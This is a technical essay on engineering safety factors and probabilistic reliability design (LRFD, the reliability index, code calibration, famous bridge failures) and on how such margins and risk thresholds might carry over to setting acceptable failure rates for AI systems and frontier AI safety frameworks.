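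Splitting the number lets toxicologists replace one part when they have better evidence and keep the other. Clausen and Cantwell report that the factor for human differences has at times been as low as 1. Toxicologists can also add factors for short studies, missing data and any other concern an expert has. If the mice were studied for only 90 days, a further factor of 5 would lower the limit to 0.1 milligrams.

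Better data can justify a larger factor as well as a smaller one. Clausen and Cantwell point out that a study might show people to be far more sensitive to a substance than rats are, which would mean the default of 10 was too low. If people are 20 times as sensitive as the test animals, an overall factor of 100 leaves only a factor of 5 for differences between people. If they are twice as sensitive, it leaves a factor of 50. The same official margin can therefore give sensitive people very different protection from two chemicals.

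### When experience misled engineers

Safety factors in construction fell from six to 1.67 after 1850, according to the lecture on the royal commission. Part of the drop comes from a change of definition, since Victorian engineers measured from the breaking point and modern ones often measure from the point where steel permanently bends. But later engineers also had better materials, better theory, and a long record of structures that had not fallen down.

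That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because a standing bridge shows only that its load has not yet exceeded its strength. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* notes that engineers rarely know the actual stresses in a structure, and that because most structures never collapse, nobody finds out how much strength they had in reserve. The Air Corps had at least measured the loads in flight before it settled on a factor of 1.5.

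In 1977 Sibly and Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents. Brady, in *The 30 year failure cycle*, describes the pattern they found in several famous bridge collapses. The engineers had made the bridges as strong as accepted practice required, but had unknowingly introduced "a new type of behaviour". A factor that hardly mattered in small bridges became decisive as designers made bridges longer or lighter. By then the profession had forgotten why the design method worked and where it stopped working.

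The Dee bridge, the longest of its type at almost 100 feet, fits this description. According to a historian cited by Henry Petroski in American Scientist (2004), the inspector who passed it disliked the design but virtually admitted that he had approved it because so many similar bridges seemed to be working. INSDAG, an Indian steel organisation, blames the bridge's collapse on a very low safety factor. Brady instead blames sideways buckling, made worse by wrought-iron ties that engineers had added for extra safety. If Brady is right, the ties put new loads on the beams.

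A large enough factor might have helped in some cases. The Tay Bridge in Scotland fell in a storm in 1879 with a train on it. Its designer had assumed barely a fifth of the wind force that may have struck it that night. A factor of 4 on the wind load would not have been enough, but a factor of 6 might have been if the workmanship had been sound.

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in the US state of Washington, was a suspension bridge more than half a mile long. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, wanted it to look slender. Its length was 72 times its width, more than twice the ratio of New York's George Washington Bridge, and its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with the George Washington's 31,000. In 1940 it began to twist in a 42-mile-per-hour wind and tore itself apart. Investigators found that the design had followed accepted practice at the time.

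Moisseiff's calculations treated the wind as a steady push, which the bridge could easily withstand. The bridge collapsed because the wind made its light deck sway, and the swaying let the wind transfer more energy to the deck until it failed. A stiffer or heavier deck would have prevented this, but stronger steel would have done little to help. The engineers who replaced the bridge added stiffening trusses.

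Earlier engineers had known that wind could destroy suspension bridges. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, had studied such failures and added trusses and diagonal cables to hold the deck still. These worked so well that later designers stopped thinking about wind and gradually took them out. The trusses and cables were a safety margin, but nobody had recorded them as one, so nobody noticed the margin shrinking. Several new suspension bridges had also begun to move in the wind before 1940, which was a warning.

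Petroski goes further. He thinks major failures happen about every 30 years, roughly once per generation of engineers, and counts the Dee, the Tay, the Quebec Bridge in 1907, Tacoma Narrows, and two bridges that collapsed during construction in 1970. The evidence for this is thin. Sibly and Walker themselves offered the timing only as a point for discussion. Petroski expected a cable-stayed bridge to fail around 2000, and when none did, he counted London's Millennium Bridge instead, which closed after three days because it swayed sideways under the crowd but did not collapse. According to Brady, Petroski also excludes the fatal collapse of a Minneapolis bridge in 2007, because it resulted from undersized steel plates and not from a new type of behaviour.

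The designers of the Millennium Bridge allowed for the downward force of people's steps but not for the much smaller sideways force. When the bridge began to move, people fell into step with it to keep their balance, which made it move more. In AISC (2006), Petroski blames such failures on the complacency that follows a long run of success.

The way a structure is used can also change, even if its design doesn't. The US Air Force began to train crews of its B-47 bomber at altitudes below 1,000 feet, where turbulence put more strain on the aircraft. Crews also refuelled more often in the air, and later versions were much heavier. AFGROW traces the Air Force's programme for monitoring the structural condition of its aircraft back to the B-47.

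### Equal factors, unequal risks

Engineers can apply a fixed safety factor without knowing the failure distribution, and an inspector can check it with simple arithmetic. If the stress in a bridge exceeds a limit of 5 tons per square inch, the violation is hard to dispute. The factor also provides some protection against errors that nobody could have included in a probability calculation.

Two structures with the same safety factor can have very different chances of failure. Zipay and colleagues offer a simple model in which loads follow a normal distribution and every structure breaks exactly at its design strength. Engineers choose a "limit load", the highest load they expect in service, and multiply it by the safety factor to get the design strength. The table shows the chance that a load exceeds this strength if the mean load is zero.

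| Where engineers set the limit load | Safety factor 1.4 | Safety factor 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 1 in 390 | 1 in 740 |
| 3 standard deviations | 1 in 75,000 | 1 in 290,000 |

Raising the safety factor from 1.4 to 1.5 makes failure two to four times less likely. Choosing a more cautious limit load, the load that the factor multiplies, makes failure around 200 to 400 times less likely without changing the factor. This choice is less visible than the choice between 1.4 and 1.5, which engineers can debate for years.

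This is the main technical reason to replace one overall factor with several, each matched to a source of variation. Larsen and Raju, in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, favour this change for spacecraft and aircraft, with factors calibrated from data on loads and strengths. Civil engineers had begun to make the change earlier, and some of them worried about it. Thorburn and MacArthur argued in 1993 that too much attention to the new factors disguised the greatest risk to the public, which was gross error in design or construction. They wrote that adjusting a factor changes how much a building costs and how well it performs in ordinary use.

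## How does load and resistance factor design calculate a margin?

Load and resistance factor design (LRFD) splits the single safety factor into several smaller ones. An engineer multiplies each load by its own load factor γ, usually above 1, and multiplies the calculated strength by a resistance factor φ, usually below 1. The design passes if the reduced strength is at least as large as the sum of the increased loads:

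φ × strength ≥ (γ₁ × load₁) + (γ₂ × load₂) + …

American engineers proposed a φ of 0.85 for steel floor beams around 1980. They multiplied the dead load (the weight of the building itself) by 1.2 and the live load (people, furniture and other contents) by 1.6. The table shows these factors applied to three beams that each carry a total load of 200.

| Dead load | Live load | Strength the beam needs | Equivalent single safety factor |
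|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 40 | (192 + 64) / 0.85 = 301 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 100 | (120 + 160) / 0.85 = 329 | 1.65 |
| 40 | 160 | (48 + 256) / 0.85 = 358 | 1.79 |

Engineers can calculate a building's own weight quite accurately, but they know much less about the live load, which is the weight of the people and things that will fill it. The margin therefore grows as the live load makes up more of the total load.

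A single safety factor applies equally to all loads. *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58*, a 1980 report from the US National Bureau of Standards, compares a heavy concrete roof with a light one, both designed for the same snow and the same allowable stresses. The heavy roof is less likely to fail because more of its load is its own weight, which is more predictable than snow.

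A single factor can also mislead engineers when two loads oppose each other. Suppose the weight of a concrete tower compresses its base with a stress of 400 pounds per square inch, and the expected wind pulls one side of the base upwards with 500. The net pull is 100. If the concrete breaks at 200, the safety factor appears to be 2. But a wind load 20% larger pulls with 600, which raises the net pull to 200 and breaks the concrete. The report links the collapse of the cooling towers at Ferrybridge in England to this kind of mistake. Under LRFD, the engineer would multiply the wind load by 1.3 and the helpful weight by 0.9, find a net pull of 650 − 360 = 290, and reject the design.

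### From loads and strengths to β

The calculation of the factors starts with two uncertain quantities in the same units, the strength R and the load Q. The structure fails if Q exceeds R. Failure here means passing a defined limit, such as the force at which a beam bends permanently, and doesn't have to mean collapse.

Engineers estimate the mean of each quantity and its coefficient of variation, V, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. They then calculate the reliability index β, the number of standard deviations between the average state of the structure and failure. If R and Q both follow lognormal distributions, meaning that their logarithms follow normal curves, a simple approximation is:

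β = ln(mean R / mean Q) / √(V_R² + V_Q²)

The numerator measures how far the average strength exceeds the average load, on a logarithmic scale. The denominator combines the spreads of strength and load. The probability of failure is Φ(−β), the share of a normal distribution that is more than β standard deviations below its mean. A β of 2 corresponds to about 1 in 44, a β of 3 to 1 in 740, and a β of 4 to 1 in 32,000.

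To size a margin, engineers choose β and solve for the ratio of mean strength to mean load. Suppose the target β is 3, V_Q is 0.20, and V_R is 0.13, which is typical of steel beams. The combined spread is √(0.13² + 0.20²), or about 0.239. Multiplying this by β gives about 0.716, and e^0.716 is about 2.05, so the mean strength must be 2.05 times the mean load.

If V_Q is 0.40, the combined spread is 0.421 and the required ratio is about 3.5. A design that kept the ratio at 2.05 would have a β below 2, and its chance of failure would rise from about 1 in 740 to more than 1 in 44. But the approximation holds only for coefficients of variation below about 0.30, and the exact lognormal calculation for a V_Q of 0.40 gives a required ratio of about 3.2.

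### From β to separate factors

To split the ratio into factors, engineers find the design point. This is the combination of high load and low strength that is just enough to cause failure and is closest to the average state, measured in standard deviations. In the example with a ratio of 2.05, the design point is about 1.65 times the mean load and about 0.81 times the mean strength, and an engineer would use these two numbers as the factors.

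With the more variable load, the simple formula puts the design point at 3.13 times the mean load and 0.89 times the mean strength. The load factor nearly doubles, and the strength needs less reduction than before. Most of the margin now covers the load because the load contributes most of the uncertainty.

Design codes apply factors to the nominal strengths and loads they specify, which can differ from the means. Steel beams are on average 7% stronger than their nominal strength, so a factor of 0.81 on the mean becomes 0.81 × 1.07, or 0.87, on the nominal value. The difference is larger for wind. The strongest wind load in 50 years averages only 78% of the nominal wind load, so the nominal value already includes part of the margin.

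Early versions of β, which engineers calculated from average values, varied with how they wrote the condition for failure. The National Bureau of Standards report gives the example of a steel beam. An engineer can say the beam fails when the bending force exceeds its bending strength, or when the stress exceeds the stress at which steel yields. These describe the same event, but using the averages gives a β of 3.97 for one description and 4.28 for the other. Read as failure probabilities, these are about 1 in 28,000 and 1 in 107,000.

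The remedy was to express each variable in its own standard deviations and measure β as the shortest distance from the average state to the failure boundary. This distance doesn't depend on how an engineer writes the equation, because the boundary stays in the same place. For the steel beam, this method and a more realistic distribution for the steel's strength gave a β of 5.14.

### Putting theory and codes together

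Engineers used several factors long before they could calculate them. *Methods of Design for Reinforced Concrete Structures Used in the USSR* (Zalesov, 1973) traces the Soviet approach to the early 1930s, when designers began to consider the stage at which a structure fails. This approach became limit-state design, in which engineers separately check each way a structure could become unfit for use. Perelmuter (2021) gives the method a 70-year history, which puts its start around 1950.

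In *Load and Resistance Factor Design* (1981), Galambos recounted how this approach came to use probability theory. Soviet engineers wrote a specification with multiple factors, Alfred Pugsley suggested the same idea in England, and American concrete engineers adopted a version of it. All of them chose the factors by intuition. Meanwhile, in the 1950s, Alfred Freudenthal set out how to calculate the probability that a structure fails. Practising engineers could make little use of his theory because it required complete probability distributions, and they seldom had enough data to determine them.

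Allin Cornell made the problem manageable in 1969 by proposing an index that can be calculated from means and standard deviations alone. Hasofer and Lind published the shortest-distance definition in 1974 (Nowak and Szerszen, 2000, *Structural reliability as applied to highway bridges*). That year, Canada issued the first specification for steel structures based on this approach.

In the United States, Galambos and Mayasandra Ravindra worked on a steel specification from 1969 and had a draft by 1978. They could estimate the strength of steel members, but they could not set the load factors alone. Most buildings combine steel, concrete and other materials, and separate load factors would have required designers to calculate the same snow load differently for each. Bruce Ellingwood of the National Bureau of Standards therefore invited Galambos, Cornell and the concrete specialist James MacGregor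 to spend the summer of 1979 working out load factors for all common building materials.

Their report came out in June 1980, and the American load standard adopted its factors in 1982. *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, Ellingwood's own account for NIST (the Bureau's later name), says the factors remained essentially unchanged for the next two decades. It also says the report influenced codes in Canada, Australia, Japan and Europe.

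### Where the targets came from

The 1980 team took its target values of β from buildings that the profession already considered satisfactory, because the formula for β does not set a target. The team worked out the weakest beams, columns and walls that the existing codes allowed, estimated how their loads and strengths varied, and calculated β for each.

The values differed widely. Typical steel beams had a β of about 2.5 under dead and live load, and typical concrete beams about 2.8. Concrete beams with minimal reinforcement against shear, the tendency of one part to slide past another, had only 2.0, and some metal members in tension had 1.5. A brick wall had a β of 7.4 if its construction had been inspected and 4.7 otherwise.

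The team chose three targets from these values and then searched for load factors that would come close to the targets. The table shows the main results, with probabilities for a single member over 50 years.

| Loads | Target β | Φ(−β) | Loads after applying the factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead and live, or dead and snow | 3.0 | 1 in 740 | 1.2 × dead + 1.6 × live (or snow) |
| Dead, live and wind | 2.5 | 1 in 160 | 1.2 × dead + 1.3 × wind + 0.5 × live |
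| Dead, live and earthquake | 1.75 | 1 in 25 | 1.2 × dead + 1.5 × earthquake + 0.5 × live |

The live load has a factor of only 0.5 in the last two rows because a building is unlikely to be at its fullest during the worst storm or earthquake in its lifetime. The team assumed that one load at a time reaches its 50-year maximum while the others stay at everyday levels.

The team chose 1.75 because existing designs had values near it and seemed to perform well. Nobody on the team argued that a 1 in 25 chance of failure in an earthquake was acceptable, but they suspected that the real risk was lower because walls, cladding and neighbouring members share the load in ways the calculation leaves out. The National Bureau of Standards report lists several possible responses, including higher wind and earthquake loads, and leaves the profession to debate the choice.

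To find the factors, the team first calculated the exact strength each type of member would need to reach its target, for many ratios of dead load to other loads. Designers want one set of factors for all these cases, but no single set meets the target exactly in every case. The team therefore looked for the set that minimised the squared differences between the strength required by the factors and the strength required by the target. It gave more weight to common cases, but estimated how common they were mostly by judgement.

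The final numbers came only partly from this search. The best factor for dead load was about 1.10, but the team used 1.2 because it doubted that engineers would accept anything so low. It also wanted the same factor for live load and snow. For steel beams under dead and live load, the search had produced a live load factor of 2.10 and a φ of 0.96. Once the team fixed the live load factor at 1.6, φ had to fall to 0.78 to compensate. With the more convenient φ of 0.85, a steel beam under equal dead and live loads has a β of 2.8, slightly below the target.

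The last step was to check the factors on typical designs. For a representative set of steel beams, β ranged from 2.1 to 3.1 under the old rules and from 2.5 to 3.0 under the new ones. Most beams changed little. A typical roof beam needed 4% more strength than before, and a typical floor beam needed 4% less.

Some of the old inconsistencies were much larger. Galambos designed a beam, continuous over two spans, by both methods that the 1978 steel specification allowed. For the same loads, one method gave a β of 5.6 and the other gave 3.5. LRFD also gave 3.5, with a beam about a fifth lighter than the one with a β of 5.6.

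This is good evidence that LRFD spreads safety more evenly, but it doesn't show that 3 is the right level. Ellingwood describes the traditional steel factor of 5/3 as a value judgement based on experience, and the β of 3 expresses much the same judgement in a new unit. The new unit helps committees apply that judgement consistently to a new material or an unusual load. The committees could instead have chosen targets by weighing the cost of strength against the cost of failure. Basing targets on past designs works only where there is a long record of designs that people are content with, which AI developers do not have.

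### The bridge target of 3.5

Bridge engineers followed the same procedure about a decade later. Andrzej Nowak and his colleagues selected around 200 American bridges, calculated the reliability of their members, and set a target β of 3.5 for the 1994 national bridge specifications. According to *AASHTO LRFD* (2008), an article in the bridge engineering magazine ASPIRE, this target is roughly the average for existing designs and corresponds to a failure rate of about 2 in 10,000 per member. Some short bridges had a β of only 1.5, which implies about 6 or 7 failures in 100, but engineers did not consider them unsafe.

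Most bridges also have several girders, and if one begins to give way, the others can take part of its load. Nowak and Szerszen estimate that β for a whole structure is typically about 2 higher than for its members. The gain is smaller when members are weak for the same reasons. Two girders that share a load, each with a β of 3.5, have a combined β of 5.3 if their failures are independent, but only 3.5 if they always fail together.

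A value of β also applies to a specific period. The bridge target covers 75 years, and GlobalSpec's description of the specifications equates it with an annual β of 4.6. Comparing that annual value with the 50-year value of 3.0 for buildings would greatly exaggerate the difference between the bridge and building targets.

The traffic data were the weakest part of the calibration. No reliable American measurements of truck weights existed, so the researchers used a survey of 9,250 trucks in Ontario. *Updating the Calibration Report for AASHTO LRFD Code* (Kulicki, Prucz and colleagues, 2007) explains that the surveyors had tried to pick out heavy trucks, which probably made the sample too heavy by an amount nobody could calculate. The researchers treated the sample as two weeks of traffic and extrapolated to the heaviest of about 20 million trucks over 75 years.

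They later decided to allow for 5,000 trucks a day instead of 1,000. In their model, this raised the average of the 75-year maximum load by at most 5%. The increase was so small because the curve they fitted to the survey falls steeply among the heaviest trucks. A steep fall is plausible, since trucks cannot be arbitrarily heavy, but two weeks of data provide little evidence of how steep it is.

The project's rules also required the researchers to assume that legal truck weights would not increase and that maintenance would preserve the bridges' original strength. The factors therefore contain no explicit allowance for a load that grows over time. Kulicki and colleagues recalculated β under the final specifications and got values between about 3.5 and 4.0 for every type of girder they examined. This confirms that the factors meet the target if the load model is right, which the recalculation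 didn't test.

### Error in the strength formula

A beam can be weaker than expected because the steel is poor, because the beam is too thin, or because the formula for its strength is inaccurate. LRFD allows for these separately. The engineers write the actual strength as the nominal strength multiplied by three ratios:

R = R_n × P × M × F

M is the actual strength of the material divided by the specified strength, and F is the same ratio for the beam's dimensions. P is a member's tested strength divided by the strength the formula predicts. Galambos calls P the "professional" factor because it measures how good the profession's theory is.

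To estimate P, engineers load beams until they fail. For ordinary steel beams under uniform bending, the 1980 report gives these values:

| Ratio | Mean | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| P (formula) | 1.02 | 0.06 |
| M (material) | 1.05 | 0.10 |
| F (dimensions) | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Strength overall | 1.07 | 0.13 |

The overall mean is the product of the three means, and the overall spread is √(0.06² + 0.10² + 0.05²), or about 0.13. The mean of P corrects for a formula that is consistently too high or too low, and the spread of P allows for errors that vary from beam to beam.

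The formula for steel beams is so accurate that its error hardly affects the margin. If the formula were worse, with a coefficient of variation of 0.25 for P, and everything else stayed the same, the overall spread in strength would be about 0.27, mostly because of the formula's error. With a V_Q of 0.20, the ratio needed for a β of 3 would rise from 2.05 to about 2.8. Some real formulas are noticeably less accurate than the one for bending, such as the one for shear in large steel plate girders, where P has a coefficient of variation of 0.11.

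Engineers can reduce this part of the margin through research. The National Bureau of Standards report separates inherent variation in steel or weather from uncertainty due to imperfect models or missing information. A better formula will make P less variable, although testing more samples of steel will not make the steel more uniform. Where the team had little data, it sometimes asked experienced engineers for a range that should contain about 95% of values, and treated that range as four standard deviations wide. The accuracy of such an estimate depends on how well the engineers judge their own uncertainty.

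P is the nearest thing in structural engineering to the error of a learned predictor. In both cases, people compare predictions with the actual quantity and widen the margin if the two often disagree. The comparison is easier for beams because engineers can measure a beam's strength by breaking it. Training can also push a chatbot towards outputs that a cost model gets wrong, whereas a beam doesn't change in response to the formula that predicts its strength.

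Even for beams, P covers only the kinds of failure that the tests include. If nobody has tested the relevant behaviour, such as the swaying of a light deck like the Tacoma Narrows Bridge's, P can have a small spread and still be badly wrong.

### Why engineers call the probabilities notional

Engineers usually call Φ(−β) a "notional" probability. They use it to compare designs and do not expect it to match the share of structures that fail. One reason is that loads, like the material strengths in Hansson's argument, have tails that engineers can rarely measure.

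Suppose a load has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 25, and the structure always breaks at exactly 200. The failure point is four standard deviations above the mean, so a calculation that uses only means and standard deviations gives a β of 4. The table compares three common distributions with that mean and standard deviation. Engineers often use one of them, the Gumbel distribution, for maximums, such as the strongest wind in a year.

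| Distribution of the load | Chance of exceeding 125 | Chance of exceeding 200 | β that matches the chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 16% | 1 in 32,000 | 4.0 |
| Lognormal | 15% | 1 in 600 | 2.9 |
| Gumbel | 14% | 1 in 300 | 2.7 |

The three curves nearly agree about loads above 125 but differ by a factor of about 100 on the chance of failure.

The 1980 team tried to reduce this problem by using a distribution suited to each load. It chose a normal curve for dead load, the Gumbel distribution for the maximum live and wind loads, and one with an even heavier tail for snow and earthquakes. At the design point, where failure was most likely, it replaced each distribution with a normal curve that had the same height and the same probability below that point. This kept the calculation of β simple while accounting for the tail near the design point. Choosing a distribution still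 took some judgement. The evidence for glued timber beams was divided between two curves, so the team tried both and found that the difference mattered less when live load or snow made up most of the total load.

Calibration against existing buildings makes such errors less damaging than they appear in the table. If engineers assume a tail that is too thin, they overestimate β for both old and new designs. Matching the two values of β still makes new buildings about as safe as old ones, even though the stated probability is wrong for both. This works only if the engineers use the same assumptions throughout and the new buildings resemble the old ones, so it doesn't justify treating the 1 in 740 as a literal probability for a completely different kind of design.

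The probabilities are also notional because they leave out most of what causes real collapses. Galambos writes that structural failures result from "errors and omissions", and that the calculation covers only the natural variation in loads and strengths. He gives no statistics on collapses, but the bridge failures at the Dee and Tacoma Narrows fit his description.

Engineers can account for small, routine mistakes by widening the spreads. Kulicki and colleagues report that the dead load figures in the bridge calibration allow for some human error. For factory-made parts, the researchers used a coefficient of variation of 0.08, though the Ontario transport ministry had suggested 0.04. No reasonable φ would make up for a gross error, such as a designer leaving out a load or a builder omitting the reinforcement, which may leave a structure with half its intended strength. Galambos expects engineers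 to guard against such errors by other means, for example by having someone else check the design and inspect the work.

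## What failure rate should a margin aim at, and what does a wider margin cost?

Engineers have to choose a target β before they can size a margin, and AI developers need a target too. In the chatbot example, outputs become unacceptable at a true harm of 0.5, and we assume the scoring model's errors are normally distributed. The table shows how far below 0.5 the system has to start blocking so that outputs just over the limit get through no more often than the developer wants.

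| Share allowed through | Margin in standard deviations | Margin if the standard deviation is 0.05 | Margin if it is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 740 | 3.0 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.3 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.0 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The less accurate model can meet only the loosest target, because the scale extends only 0.5 below the limit. To meet a stricter target, the developer would need a better model or a second safeguard. With the more accurate model, all three margins are possible, and the developer can't determine which one is right from data on the model's errors, however much they collect.

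### How building codes vary the target

The team that wrote the American load factors took its targets from existing buildings. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), which publishes a model code for probabilistic design, instead weighed costs against benefits for some simple example structures. JCSS's *Target Reliability* gives these values of β, with the chance of failure in one year:

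| Cost of added safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 (1 in 1,000) | 3.3 (1 in 2,000) | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) |
| Normal | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) |
| Small | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) | 4.7 (1 in a million) |

The middle value, 4.2, is for the most common design situation. A 1 in 100,000 chance of failure each year adds up to about 1 in 2,000 over 50 years, which corresponds to a β of 3.3, close to the American 3.0.

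Engineers classify the consequences of a failure by adding its direct cost to the cost of construction and dividing the sum by the cost of construction. The consequences are minor if this ratio is below 2, as for silos and masts. The ratio is between 2 and 5 for offices and apartment buildings, and between 5 and 10 for hospitals, theatres and main bridges.

Suppose an office building costs $10 million to build and its failure would cost another $30 million, so the ratio of total cost to construction cost is 4. Lowering the annual chance of failure from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 reduces the expected loss by $2,700 a year, or $135,000 over 50 years, ignoring interest. If the reinforcement needed to do this costs $50,000, the owner should buy it, but if it costs $500,000, the owner should accept the higher failure rate.

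These calculations become controversial when the main loss is human life. JCSS suggests working out a design's cost per life saved and comparing it with that of similar systems. It also recommends a higher β for parts that would fail suddenly than for parts that would give some warning first.

JCSS advises engineers to choose a lower reliability target when the loads or strengths have a coefficient of variation above 40%, as in many earthquakes and accidents, because a high target would cost too much. An AI developer could use the same reasoning to excuse a high failure rate, arguing that safety is expensive because its predictor is poor. But the JCSS table only goes up to a ratio of 10. Beyond that, if the cost of failure is also large in absolute terms, JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis and warns that the conclusion might be not to build at all.

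The table is less exact than it looks, and no one knows exactly what failure rate society accepts for buildings. In a set of course slides, JCSS (2025) calls its classes coarse and says it is difficult to decide which one a structure belongs to. The US National Academies say the targets for high-consequence events are chosen "somewhat arbitrarily" and by judgement.

### Limits for aircraft, reactors and mass-casualty accidents

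Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, collected limits from several other industries.

| Setting | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| UK nuclear plants | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
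| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year, acceptable at 1 in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion a year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

Many regulators set two limits like these. Risks above the upper limit are unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce them. Between the two limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

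These figures are hard to apply to AI because they depend on the unit used to count failures. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) calculates that one failure in a billion flight hours is one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. A chatbot that answers a billion requests a day and fails on one in a billion would fail about once a day.

British and Swiss regulators also disagree, with limits for an accident of the same size that differ by a factor of 100,000. If errors follow a normal curve, meeting the stricter limit only requires widening the margin from 3.7 to 6.0 standard deviations. But if the predictor cannot detect 1% of dangerous outputs, no margin of a practical size will meet either limit.

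Some regulators are stricter about large accidents than the number of deaths alone would justify. The Dutch nuclear limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident with 10 deaths and 1 in a billion a year for one with 1,000 deaths, so an accident that kills 100 times as many people has to be 10,000 times as rare.

### Proposed limits for AI

Koessler and colleagues want AI companies to start from a *risk threshold*, a limit on how likely a given harm may be, and work backwards to the capabilities that would push the risk over that limit. They want companies to base decisions mainly on these capability thresholds, because companies can test a model's abilities much more reliably than they can estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

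Suppose the risk threshold is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model enables an attack with 1,000 deaths. If the company expects ten groups a year to try, the model can give each group at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. If it expects 100 groups, the limit falls to 1 in a million. A company unsure how many groups will try could set this limit wrong by a factor of ten before it has tested anything.

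A risk threshold commits a company to a limit before it sees its results, because afterwards it has more reason to argue that whatever risk it found is acceptable. The company can still understate the risk in its estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies have different assessors evaluate different steps towards the harm, so that no single assessor determines the overall estimate.

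*Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed numerical thresholds for the AI Safety Levels (ASL) in Anthropic's 2023 policy, which required stronger protections at each level. It tentatively suggested that ASL-4 should begin when the annual risk of a catastrophe killing at least 1,000 people reaches a chosen threshold between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 billion, the range of maximum tolerances in a survey of other industries. ASL-3 should begin at a risk 100 times lower, so a company that chose 1 in 10,000 for ASL-4 would put ASL-3 at 1 in a million. Both thresholds refer to the risk before any safeguards.

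Anthropic's tentative threshold for misuse at ASL-4 was AI becoming the primary source of risk in a major area, such as biological weapons. Anderson-Samways and colleagues take this to mean that the risk from AI equals the risk from everything else. They cite an estimate that, without AI, the chance of a biological attack with over 1,000 deaths is above 1% a year, which is at least 100 times the loosest limit in their range. Because this threshold is relative, it also moves with the risk from other sources. If that risk rose to 10% a year, the risk from AI could reach 10% before ASL-4 applied.

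The two proposed levels differ by a factor of 100 because that is the usual distance between "maximum" and "broadly acceptable" risks in other industries. The gap resembles a safety factor, but nobody derived it from the errors in AI risk estimates. If a company underestimates a risk by a factor of 1,000, it may place a model that has reached ASL-4 below ASL-3.

The numbers in later proposals are mostly illustrations. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) imagine a scheme in which a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable and a 5% chance is not. They recommend numerical tiers where there is enough data, which may be the case for cyberattacks, and written scenarios elsewhere.

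Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want a public authority to set the acceptable failure probability before anyone tests the system. Their example is a camera system that triggers a car's emergency brakes, for which they borrow the aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours as a total budget. If sensor noise is always present, glare affects 10% of driving hours and scratches on the lens affect 1%, the authority could allow 0.4 failures per billion hours from noise, 3 per billion hours of glare and 30 per billion hours with a scratched lens. Weighted by how often each condition occurs, these add up to 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1 failure per billion hours. The budget covers only random disturbances, so a certificate based on it would provide little assurance against deliberate misuse.

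According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), no company expressed its risk tolerance as a product of severity and probability. xAI came fairly close, with a misuse threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. That threshold specifies how severe an event must be to count, but a developer also needs a maximum acceptable probability to size a margin.

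Many companies instead ask how much risk a new model adds to a baseline, such as their previous model or a competitor's. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that the total risk can then rise gradually without being noticed. If each release may add up to 10% to the risk of the one before, ten releases can multiply the risk by about 2.6 without any release breaking the rule.

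### Who should choose the number?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West object to AI companies deciding how much risk is acceptable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, technologists should only measure a risk, and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of one death a year per 10,000 people, about the level of risk people accept in everyday life. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have taken this decision from the public, and use talk of an arms race and existential risk to justify lower standards.

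Four engineers worked out the β of 3 for American buildings over a summer, which doesn't fit their claim that American safety thresholds came largely from broad democratic deliberation. The engineers had two excuses: they were copying a level of safety that people already lived with, and they weren't selling the buildings. An AI company has no such level to copy, and it sells the system whose margin it sets.

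Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators are the most legitimate actors to set the limit, since most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. They still want companies to begin, because a company accepts some level of risk every time it releases a model, whether or not it names a figure. That seems partly right, since the public can hardly reject a level of risk that nobody has stated. But the first figure could stick. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators had apparently reviewed and copied thresholds from other industries or countries, and an AI regulator might do the same with a number that a company chose.

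AI experts mostly don't want companies to set thresholds alone. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 of them to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). "Thresholds should be set solely by AI companies" got the lowest average, −1.43. The experts also disagreed, though less strongly, with leaving the decision solely to governments (−0.42). They strongly agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), but agreed only weakly that thresholds should be numerical (0.62).

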